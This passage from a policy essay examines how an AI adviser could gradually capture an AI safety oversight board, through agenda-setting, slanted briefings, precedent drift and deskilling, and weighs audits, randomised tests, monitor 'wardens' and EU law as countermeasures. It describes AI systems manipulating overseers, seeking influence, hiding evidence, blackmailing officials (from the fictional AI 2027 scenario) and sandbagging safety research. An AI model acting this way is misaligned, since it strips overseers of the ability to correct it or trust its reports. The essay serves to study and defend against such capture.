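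Cycles like this are not especially common. If every possible ranking were equally likely, three members choosing among three options would produce a cycle about 6% of the time. If the members differed only in how cautious they were, and each preferred options closer to their own level of caution, there would be no cycle. The cycle in the example depends on the statistician, who would accept the cautious option or the bold one but dislikes the compromise.

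Cycles are harder to avoid when a decision has several parts, such as how many people may use a system and how long the monitoring lasts. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that, in such decisions, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, even to one that every member likes less than the starting point, unless some option can win or tie against every other. He assumed that members always vote sincerely for whichever option is closer to their ideal. To steer the votes this way, whoever sets the agenda must also know what the members want and be free to hold as many votes as needed.

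A real board would probably become suspicious if its adviser proposed twelve votes on one application. But an AI adviser that had read all the reasons members gave in the past might know their preferences better than any human chair does, and it could need only two or three well-chosen votes.

Members can partly protect themselves by looking ahead. In the first row of the table, the lawyer could foresee that a trial would lose to monitoring, the option she likes least. She should therefore vote to postpone in the first round, and postponement would then win. If everyone looks ahead like this, the order of the votes still decides the outcome, but the winner is different. A better defence is for each member to rank all the options in writing before anyone chooses the order. The panel would then see the cycle and could settle it by a rule adopted in advance. This only works for options that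 somebody has thought to list.

### What can resist a shared adviser

The obvious remedy is to give the members different advisers. Suppose five members have five advisers whose leans are unrelated, and each member follows her own adviser 86% of the time. If one adviser reverses its lean on a close case, its member's chance of approving changes by 72 points. But her vote decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly, which happens three times in eight. So the board's chance of approving changes by 27 points, compared with 96 points when all five members share one adviser.

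That calculation holds only if the advisers' biases are unrelated, which is doubtful when many companies' models share a bias in favour of AI. Five copies of the same model would be even less use, because they would in effect be a single adviser.

A single dissenter can do much more by arguing than by voting. Suppose four of a board's five members, who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way, follow the adviser 86% of the time on close cases. Even if the fifth ignores it completely, the board still follows the adviser's lean on 95% of those cases. If her objections reduced the others' rate from 86% to 65%, the board's rate would fall to about 72%. Kwak suggests making this a permanent job for an independent devil's advocate inside the agency, who would make the other officials justify themselves with evidence.

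Adversarial hearings do something similar for the whole board, because every member hears the opposing case from someone who wants to win. Kwak discusses several versions, including an official advocate for the public and a scheme that gives an outside group full access to the regulatory process and standing to enforce the rules. But it is hard to find opponents who keep taking part. A coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations joined the debate when Congress considered financial reform in 2009 and 2010. The work then moved to the agencies, where the details mattered and few people were watching. Early in 2011, the head of one agency estimated that over 90% of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had probably been with large institutions or corporations. AI could help, because it greatly reduces the work a small group must do to read a long file and prepare a case.

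Courts can overrule a captured body, but they have often relied on its expertise. In Smiley's case, the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator even though it recognised that the lawsuit had apparently prompted the rule. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges have had less reason to defer to agencies on what a law means. But they still usually review an agency's decision on the record that the agency compiled, so if the adviser assembled it, the judge may be reading the same selection of facts as the board.

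Journalists and academics can look for facts outside the industry, but they may also depend on it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues cite an analysis in which 67% of the quotes in New York Times coverage came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. They also describe how AI companies fund university research and sponsor conferences on the harms of algorithms. In their own study of 100 news articles, they found 249 instances of methods that can lead to capture, most often attempts to shape how people talk and think about AI, or to get around the law. They say this count doesn't measure how much capture there is. A company that pays for research or gives interviews hasn't necessarily captured anyone, and reporters quote companies partly because companies know what they are building.

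For the safety board, the number of checks matters less than whether they draw on different sources. The devil's advocate, the opposing lawyer, the judge's clerk and the reporter may all dislike the developer and have no contact with one another. But if they all rely on the same AI model to summarise the 3,000-page file, they could all miss the question that the board's adviser left off its list. At least one of them needs to read the original file, or enough of it to notice what the summary omits.

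## How could an oversight body lose control over several years?

Capture lasts, so an adviser that sways the safety board for one season hasn't captured it. If the board notices in the first year that its adviser favours approval, it can cancel the contract and go back to reading the files. Doing so after several years might be much harder. Nobody has documented an oversight body going through the whole process with an AI adviser, so the sequence below is a hypothesis. The evidence for its steps ranges from decent to none.

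### Useful help becomes routine

The board takes on the adviser because its members can't read every file. At first the adviser only summarises files and looks up past cases. It does this well, and the board probably makes better decisions than before. When analysts worked with an AI agent in the experiment described earlier, far fewer of their analyses had serious flaws, so a board that refused such help might be failing the public.

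Governments are adopting AI tools quickly. In January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and that leading models would soon be on all its networks, including classified ones. Sandle (2026), in *AI arrives in Parliament*, expects Sweden's debate about chatbots and lawmakers to reach Canada and other countries. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push states to adopt AI, because a state that relies on slower human officials may fall behind its rivals. Leaders may also like that an AI, if they can control it, doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

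All this is evidence that institutions have adopted AI, but not that they defer to it. A department can put a model on every computer and still ignore its advice on important questions, and there is very little public evidence on how far officials follow such advice. At this stage the board can also easily stop using the model, because its members and staff still remember how they worked without it.

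Once the summaries prove reliable, the board asks the adviser to draft its decisions too. This saves days of work and makes the decisions more consistent. We have already seen how a draft can influence the person who edits it, but over several years drafts also become precedents. Suppose a decision from March says that the board doesn't normally refuse a system over one isolated failure. The adviser wrote that sentence and nobody gave it much thought. In September a member cites it as the board's own policy. A written precedent keeps its force longer than an argument, which people forget. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in an oversight body. To undo it, members would have to start writing their own decisions again and search the old ones for policies that none of them had argued for.

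The members also check less. This is partly sensible, because checking a trusted adviser rarely changes the decision, but it is partly fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise AI agents have to approve one action after another, and many stop paying close attention. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. A board member might similarly assume that a draft is sound because the summary matches the file.

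Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop: developers often train models on human feedback, so a careless approval could train the next model to produce similar work, even if that work was flawed. Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, and much of it concerns software users rather than regulators. They suggest rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses. These measures could work quickly on a board whose members had only stopped checking, because they would still know how to check.

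### Do overseers lose their skill?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that as a machine takes over more of a job, its human operators get less practice, yet they must still step in when it fails. She called this an irony of automation.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that helps doctors spot adenomas, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before, but in only 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The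 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

If exposure to AI caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found. But the study wasn't randomized, and patients in the earlier and later periods differed in sex ratio and in how many had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences, though Zhou thinks others probably remained. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

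A newer Norwegian trial is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
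|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the tool. Neither group was significantly worse after losing it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided performance fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

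If the same holds for the safety board, its members might recover their old skills fairly soon after giving up the adviser. But I expect the board would be worse off than the doctors. A doctor with an AI tool still looks at every patient's bowel, whereas a board member who relies on summaries may stop opening the files. Laboratories also check the growths that doctors remove, while the board may wait years to learn whether a system was safe. The most direct remedy is for members to keep deciding some cases without the adviser.

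### New members and a new mandate

Suppose each member serves five years and one seat changes hands every year. By the end of the fifth year, nobody on the board has worked there without the adviser. The newest member learned the job from the adviser's summaries and from past decisions it had drafted, so she may never have had the skill of reading a safety file.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never build the knowledge they need to take over from it. The Norwegian trial doesn't really test this, since even the less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Their improvement also didn't clearly last once the tool was gone, so working with a good tool may not teach people much. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will invest less in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. A talented student might decide against a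 career in safety analysis years before AI can do the job.

New members can also help a board, because they may be more sceptical of the adviser than colleagues who have grown used to it, especially if they come from places that don't use it. The board could have them spend their first months reading files without the adviser. But if it waits to do this until nobody can teach them, it will need several years to rebuild its expertise.

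The board's mandate may change next. Suppose the original law required it to refuse any system with an unexplained safety failure. After 200 decisions, the adviser reports that this rule has delayed many useful systems and proposes replacing it with a "proportionate response" to failed tests. The members support the change, which matches what they already do. The legislators who vote on the change may be consulting a similar model. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to officially keep making the decisions while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law means.

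After this change, an outsider who compared the board's decisions with the law would find nothing wrong. There is no direct evidence of an AI adviser changing a mandate like this, although human regulators have rewritten rules in ways that suited an industry, as in the Citibank case. The new rule might also be better, because safety tests go out of date, and a good adviser should tell the board when its rules no longer make sense. If the new rule turns out to be a mistake, the legislature can restore the old one, but only if somebody remembers why it existed.

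By now the board might be deciding 200 cases a year instead of 40, with fewer staff. Developers also use AI, so their applications have grown longer. The board could still dismiss its adviser, but it would immediately face a queue of applications that its staff could not review. It could refuse all applications until it had rebuilt its staff, which may be the most important power it has left. But developers and their customers would object, and the legislature might overrule it.

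In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed a much larger version of this problem, in which people have delegated work to 100 billion AI workers. People couldn't easily reverse the change, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the AIs could stop them. A safety board could become unable to do its work without its adviser long before the adviser could stop the board from taking that work back. Keeping a small staff who can handle urgent cases without the adviser would help, although they would look wasteful in every year the board didn't need them.

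### A simple model of drift

Suppose the board approves a system only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe, while the adviser's drafts use a threshold of 60%. Each quarter, the board's standard moves 5% of the remaining distance towards the adviser's. In the first quarter it falls by 1.5 points, to 88.5%, which nobody is likely to notice.

After *t* quarters, 0.95 to the power of *t* of the original gap remains. Five years is 20 quarters, and 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36, so about 64% of the gap has closed.

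Suppose a court, a persistent critic or some other force outside the board pulls the standard back toward the original 90% just as strongly, closing 5% of the distance each quarter. The two forces balance at 75%, halfway between 90% and 60%.

| Time | Board's standard with no corrective | Board's standard with an equal corrective |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 year | 84% | 85% |
| 3 years | 76% | 79% |
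| 5 years | 71% | 77% |
| 10 years | 64% | 75% |

After one year the corrective has made almost no difference, so a board that reviews its safeguards too early might wrongly conclude that they are useless. Suppose that each quarter the adviser moves the board a share *p* of the remaining distance toward the adviser's position, and the corrective moves it a share *c* of the distance back toward its original position. The drift then stops at *p*/(*p* + *c*) of the gap between the two positions. To limit the drift to a tenth of the gap, *c* must be nine times *p*.

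A lower standard also makes the board easier to steer with true information. If the adviser designs the safety test to win approvals, as in the earlier example, about 3 unsafe systems in every 100 applications can get past a board that insists on 90%, and about 12 can get past a board that accepts 71%.

The 5% figure is invented and may be far too high. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effects of quiet persuasion built up over eight weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 60% of a conversation's effect had faded after a month. If a board's standard returned even 60% of the way to its starting point each quarter, the drift would stop at about 8% of the gap. Precedents and new members would weaken this protection, because precedents don't fade and new members have no older standard to return to.

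The model also assumes that the adviser's standard never changes, but companies often replace their AI models, and the next one might lean the other way. One serious accident could also undo years of drift in a week. But the drift might speed up as members lost their skills, and the corrective might weaken if the court or the critic began to rely on the same adviser.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a process in which safeguards weaken over time. As institutions delegate more, their people become less capable, which leads the institutions to delegate still more. Safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it, because they depend on the same human expertise that is disappearing. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data on any real institution, so I wouldn't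 put any weight on them. But it seems right that a safeguard can fail if it needs experts the oversight body no longer employs.

### Drift that nobody intends, and capture by design

None of the steps so far requires anyone to want the board to lose control. Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people might lose control to AI, whether or not an AI system is trying to bring that about.

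One cause of this loss of control is that some goals are easier to measure than others. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many arguments and see which ones work. If you want to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, trial and error won't work, because you can't easily tell whether you have succeeded. Similarly, the company behind the board's adviser can count how many drafts the members accept, but not how often they understood the risk. If it trains the adviser to produce drafts that members accept, the adviser will get better at winning their agreement, even if the company only wanted satisfied customers.

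Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone recognises that something has gone wrong. He thinks informed people would disagree about whether AI systems were really pursuing worse goals than shareholders and corrupt officials already do.

The second possibility is that training produces some AI systems that seek influence. At first they would mostly gain it by being useful, such as by making reasonable policy recommendations so that more people consult them. Choosing the systems that seem most trustworthy might not screen them out, because seeming trustworthy would be their best strategy. Eventually, leaders might discover that their authority was only nominal. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

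Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their people partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and because officials and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work, a government could drift away from what people want even though each AI system was following its instructions. Oversight boards might survive but struggle to control the AI systems that carried out policy, and they might need more AI to review those systems. Kulveit and colleagues support limits on AI's role but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because people gain more by getting around the limits as AI becomes more useful.

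*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes deliberate capture. A whistleblower reveals that the most advanced AI at the company OpenBrain may be misaligned, and the American government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using the AI. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes as a compromise that the company add some safety training and monitoring but continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue.

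The AI's successor works out what evidence would make the committee intervene and what would make it more trusting, then makes sure the members see only the second kind. This is fairly easy because they have already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. Delighted with the results, they give the AI more autonomy. Senior officials soon spend hours a day talking to it, and losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. The AI might occasionally blackmail a stubborn official, but it relies mainly on good advice that it sometimes skews in its own favor.

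In the scenario's other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, who help find enough evidence to shut the AI down. The two futures therefore depend on two members' votes, and an adviser's lean has the most effect on close questions like this one. A story like this can show how the pieces might fit together, but not how likely that is. The committee is also won over within weeks, much faster than in the sequence for the safety board.

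Deliberate capture is harder to fix than drift because the adviser can adapt to correction. If the adviser unintentionally gives too little weight to isolated failures, the board can point this out and check whether the next drafts improve. An adviser that wanted approvals might correct that fault and start to play down something else. The first few years of decisions could look identical in both cases. If new biases kept appearing after each correction, all favouring the same party, the board would have good reason to suspect they were deliberate.

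### Would anyone stop it?

Democracies have survived biased advisers before. Generals overstate the threats they specialise in, and economists have political views. But human advisers tend to disagree with each other, and each can reach only a few officials. A single AI could brief all five members of the board and the legislators who oversee them, and also choose which dissenting memos they read. I think the comparison with human advisers is still reassuring as long as the members can follow an argument between two opposing experts, but it wouldn't be if cases became too complicated or too urgent for that.

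Some people would also say that persuasion is the wrong word for most of this. The members follow the adviser because it is usually right, much as patients follow a surgeon. This seems largely correct, since hardly any of the board's decline depends on the adviser's eloquence. If the problem is deference to a competent adviser, rules against manipulative language won't do much, and the priority should be to build advisers that deserve trust.

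The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, goes further and argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It adds that refusing might even be a grave mistake. This could well be right for many government decisions, but it is harder to apply to a board that exists to find out whether AI systems are safe. Such a board would first need enough independent skill to establish that its own AI adviser was aligned.

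Competition might protect the board, since a rival company would gain customers by showing that the adviser had hidden a failed test. This could work well if the rival could see the file, although it wouldn't correct a bias that all the companies' models shared. The board's members would also have to be willing to listen. The same critique tries to make the best case for the view it opposes, and describes a scenario in which people choose AIs that play down long-term risks. They take warnings as attacks on their status and ignore rigorous studies showing that their AIs are less reliable. A board that had approved 200 systems on its adviser's recommendation might also not want to hear that the adviser was biased.

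Institutions sometimes correct themselves. In Britain, police supported a ban on Israeli football fans with evidence that AI had made up, including a visit by the team that never happened. The mistake became a national controversy, and the local police chief left over it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help, and that much of the work on it can therefore wait. It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long. AI systems that were aligned enough would help researchers fix the remaining problems, and systems that sabotaged this work would pose the more familiar danger of AI seeking power. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

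The police case is encouraging, but the error there was easy to prove because it concerned whether a visit had happened. If a board's standard slips from 90% to 71%, there may be no false statement for a journalist to find. Christiano also worries that people who are good at fixing small failures may never experience the medium-sized failure that would push them into larger reforms. So time helps only if somebody measures the drift while the board still has staff who can act on the result.

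The critique is mainly about whether all of humanity could lose power, but a safety board could lose control without anything so extreme. If the board's decisions came to serve the company behind its adviser, that company would gain power at the public's expense. The critique acknowledges a serious risk that AI could concentrate power in the hands of a few people.

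## Can audits detect the influence, and what limits it?

Auditors can fail to notice a board's standard slipping from 90% to 71%, even with five years to do so. Suppose the legislature sends an auditor every year. She checks that enough members attended, that they declared their interests, that the developer filed every document the law requires, and that each decision gives reasons. The board did all of this properly, so she finds nothing wrong.

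### Why an ordinary audit finds nothing

Checking procedure is a sensible way to look for bribery, which often leaves behind a payment or an undeclared interest, but a slanted briefing need not break any procedural rule. If the adviser also drafts the board's reasons, the paperwork may even look better than before.

Even if the auditor also checks whether each decision was right, each approval will look reasonable on its own, because the adviser's lean matters most in close cases, where a careful board could defend either answer. She also cannot apply the counterfactual test to past decisions, because nobody saw what the board would have decided if the adviser had leaned the other way. The board's accuracy may not reveal the influence either, since a steered board can be right as often as it was before.

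The auditor is also short of time. If she relies on the same AI model as the board, she may miss whatever the board missed, and her agreement would look like independent confirmation.

Much of the evidence also comes from the developer, which runs the safety tests and may use its own AI to run them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing this in its output. If a test finds no problem, the auditor can't easily tell whether the system is safe or the test was poor. Evaluators who work inside the company can check some of this, but they can't publish everything they find.

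### How long would the statistics take?

An auditor who can't learn much from single decisions might look at totals instead. Suppose the board approved half of all applications before it had an adviser, and the adviser has raised the underlying rate to 55%, which means two extra approvals a year.

By the usual standards, she wants only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size (80% power). The number of decisions she needs from each period is

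n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, the middle bracket measures how much approvals vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference she wants to detect. She needs 1,560 decisions from before the adviser arrived and another 1,560 from after. At 40 decisions a year, each set would take the board 39 years, or 78 years in total.

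Larger changes take far fewer decisions to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the difference. But even with five years of decisions from each period, an audit could reliably detect only a rise of about 14 points or more.

Twenty similar boards using the same adviser would produce 1,560 decisions in about two years, so an auditor who covered all of them would have a much better chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate. She still couldn't be sure what caused it, since developers might have started submitting safer systems. A steady approval rate wouldn't clear the adviser either, because the applications might have got worse while the boards' standards fell.

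### Randomising the adviser's lean

Deliberately changing the lean and seeing whether the decisions change too is much faster. Herdagdelen and colleagues used coin flips to assign leans when they studied analysts, and an auditor could test a board the same way. She would collect some close cases, invented or adapted from old files, and prepare two honest briefings for each, one making the best case for approval and the other the best case for refusal. She would then flip a coin to decide which one the board reads.

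If the briefing's lean has no effect, the board's decision will match it about half the time, however good or bad the applications are. If the board follows the lean 86% of the time, as the analysts did, she can expect about 17 matches in 20 cases. A board that ignored the lean would reach 15 or more matches only about 2% of the time. With 15 matches as the threshold, 20 test cases would expose deference this strong about 95% of the time.

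The table shows roughly how many cases she needs for 80% power at the 5% level.

| How often the board follows the lean | Difference in approvals between the two leans | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 72 points | 15 |
| 70% | 40 points | 50 |
| 60% | 20 points | 200 |
| 52.5% | 5 points | 3,100 |

The total in the last row is about the same as in the 78-year comparison, so randomising doesn't make a small influence easier to detect. Randomising helps because the auditor can reverse the lean completely and pick cases where it is likely to matter. It also rules out other explanations, such as safer applications. But she would still miss an influence that adds two approvals a year.

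She could learn more from each case by flipping a coin for each member to decide whether they read a briefing that argues for approval or one that argues for refusal. All five would have the same file, so a consistent gap between the two groups' votes would have to come from the briefings. The members would need to vote before talking to each other, so this version would test their individual judgments but not their discussion.

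The method has serious limits. It measures how far the board would follow biased advice, but not whether its usual adviser is biased. The auditor would have to test the adviser separately, for instance by giving it the same file under different developers' names. Following the adviser also isn't always a mistake, since a board has good reason to listen to a reliable one.

Members may also be more careful if they know they are being tested. Keeping the test secret would mean deceiving them, and using live applications would be hard to justify because developers and the public are entitled to a real decision.

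The board might also pass because it has already absorbed the adviser's standard. If members now believe that one isolated failure never justifies refusal, they will approve the system after reading either briefing, and the auditor will conclude that they think for themselves. Both briefings could also leave out the same important question. The auditor could partly correct for this by changing the names in some cases the board decided before it had an adviser, then checking whether it still decides them the same way. It would be best to prepare these cases in the first year, while the members still have their old standard.

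### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest safeguard is the provisional vote suggested earlier, which members write down before they hear from the adviser. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher there, describes doing something similar with AI models because he worries he will tend to accept whatever they give him. This is one person's habit, and the evidence that it protects people is mixed. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the AI agent disagreed.

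Early votes are more useful as a record. Suppose 12 of the members' 200 votes in a year change from refusal to approval after the briefing and 2 change the other way. That is a net shift of 5 points, which would take 78 years to detect in the approval rate. But if changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, so the auditor could detect the pattern within a year.

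This calculation treats the votes as independent, which is too optimistic an assumption when five people read the same briefing. A shift towards approval may also be right, if the file looks worse at first than it is. Members would also have to spend perhaps one or two of their six days reading the original file, because early votes based only on the adviser's summary would already reflect its influence.

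A control panel that never uses the adviser could decide some of the same cases as the board. Nobody seems to have tried this with an oversight body and an AI adviser. If the panel took eight randomly chosen cases a year and spent six days on each, it would need 48 working days, a fifth of the board's own time. This is feasible, but the panel would be a weak statistical test of the adviser's influence. Suppose the board approves what the panel refuses in 10% of cases, and the reverse happens in 5%. Even if the panel decided all 40 cases every year, it would take about 12 years to show reliably that the difference wasn't chance. The panel would be more useful for keeping some people in practice at reading files, and for showing the board how others had reasoned about the same case.

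A rival adviser can help immediately by pointing out the failed test on page nine, and the laboratory evidence on competing advisers is encouraging. But the board has to pay for two advisers and read advice from both, and the rival may lack access to the full file or share the first adviser's bias.

The board could instead flip a coin to decide which of two advisers briefs each case. This costs less, and it tests the real advisers on real decisions without deceiving anyone. But five years of cases would reliably reveal a gap between the two advisers' approval rates only if it were at least about 20 percentage points, and would reveal no gap if both advisers lean the same way. Rotating the board's members might reduce fatigue and shared habits, but the board would lose experience.

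Software that records which sentences the adviser wrote would be cheap, and it would show a reader when the adviser had supplied most of a decision's reasoning. But it would miss anything the adviser left out, and any of the adviser's ideas that members had put into their own words. Logging which parts of the original file the members opened might be more informative. If nobody had opened the results of the twelfth test, the auditor would know to start with those.

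RAND is developing a broader check, called an agency audit, to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring which groups of participants can together settle a decision, how small those groups can be, and how many of their members are human. They also recommend testing whether an organisation could return to human decision-making if it had to. A board could run this test by working without its adviser for a week.

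On paper, though, any three of the board's five members can settle a decision, even if all three always follow the adviser. Moon and Boudreaux recognise this kind of problem, listing control over which options people see as one of three ways AI can reduce human control. Researchers still have to design tests for it.

Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. Overrides are easy to count, but the number is hard to interpret because a good adviser gives people few reasons to override it. An adviser could also raise the number by adding an excessive condition to every draft for the members to strike out.

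### A second AI that watches the first

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a more active defence called a warden, a second AI model that reads a person's conversation with an AI adviser and sends the person a private note if it detects manipulation. The warden can't see the adviser's private reasoning or block its messages.

In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose which of two candidates to hire, how much of their computer to open to a coding agent, which business plan to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four decisions, picked at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that paid the broker a high fee. In those decisions, people did what the AI wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

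This is a large effect for a simple tool, and the warden was a weaker model than the adviser it monitored. The warden worked less well in the hiring decision, where the 19-point drop was not statistically significant. Nobody made the decisions without an AI, so some people might have chosen the option the AI steered them toward anyway.

The warden also made people warier of good advice. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the hiring decision, the warden too often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment decision, it sometimes treated advice to seek the best expected return as possible manipulation. Some of the loss was harmless, because people who refused to open a folder often offered to upload the one file the agent needed.

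So a warden prevents about 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a dishonest adviser and causes about 9 in every 100 with an honest one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warden is worth having only if more than about a fifth of the conversations are with a dishonest adviser. A safety board might want a warden even if the share is lower, since approving a dangerous system is usually much worse than delaying a safe one.

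Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the people. Wardens no more capable than the models they protected cut the adversary's success from 34.7% to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8%. This is encouraging for a board that can't find a checker as capable as its adviser. But in most cases the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well a warden would protect a board.

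A warden would probably have more trouble with the page-nine briefing, which contains none of the signs the warden was told to look for, such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure. The Google DeepMind experiments showed that an AI can change many minds without such tactics. To notice what the briefing left out, the warden would also have to read the whole file, not just the conversation.

The warden is also an adviser and can have its own lean. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, yet it led some of them to abandon good decisions. In the main experiment, the adviser and the warden were both Google models. If two models share a bias in favour of AI, the warden may fail to flag it. Anyone who controlled the warden could also steer the board, for example by having it object only to arguments for refusal. An auditor should therefore test the board's response to the warden's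 lean in the same way as its response to the adviser's.

### Why some warnings work

The warden's success is surprising because simpler warnings have failed. Telling people that an autocomplete tool was biased did not protect them, and neither did telling investors that a chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that warning people about a chatbot's political bias partly protected them from its persuasion. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from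 that party. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation.

People who saw no warning moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a five-step scale, while those who saw the strongest warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less. A more general notice that mentioned bias without giving it a political direction reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did.

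Warnings may therefore work better when they tell people which way an adviser leans. The simulated warden conversations support this, because the adversary succeeded 23 points less often when the warden explained its concern than when it only announced a risk. Being able to argue may also help. The strongest political warning led people to write more and push back more, whereas autocomplete gives them nobody to argue with. That can't be the whole explanation, since the bank's investors were also talking to a chatbot. Politics probably mattered too, because people are used to defending their party's side.

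But ChatGPT was correcting mistakes in this experiment, so the warning left people with less accurate beliefs. Among those who had held a mistaken belief strongly, the share who completely changed their minds fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning made people more resistant to persuasion but no better at judging the evidence. If an auditor told a board that its adviser leaned towards approval, members might resist good arguments for approval along with bad ones. A developer could also discredit an honest adviser by accusing it of bias. So a board should want evidence that an adviser leans one way before it acts on a warning.

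### What law and company policy cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation by AI. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only if the AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

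Parts of the ban fit the page-nine briefing surprisingly well. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, in which an AI draws attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The harm can fall on someone other than the person misled, so injuries from an unsafe system might count. Cumulative effects matter too. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

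However, the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, or incidental manipulative behaviour if the developer has taken suitable precautions. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, and they must find a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. An auditor would struggle to establish that link for a single close decision. The Commission notes that the guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation.

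*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that Article 5 misses AI output that is accurate but misleading, partly because it bans only intentional manipulation. The Commission disagrees that the ban is limited to intentional manipulation, and cites consumer law under which accurate information can mislead. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) raises the stronger objection that significant harm is likely to be difficult to prove for chatbots, even though the Act recognises that harm can build up over time. Harm would be even harder to prove in the case of a board whose standard had slipped if the systems it approved had not yet hurt anyone.

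So Article 5 might cover a deliberately misleading briefing that led the board to approve a harmful system, but probably not an honest adviser whose unintended bias lowers the board's standard over several years.

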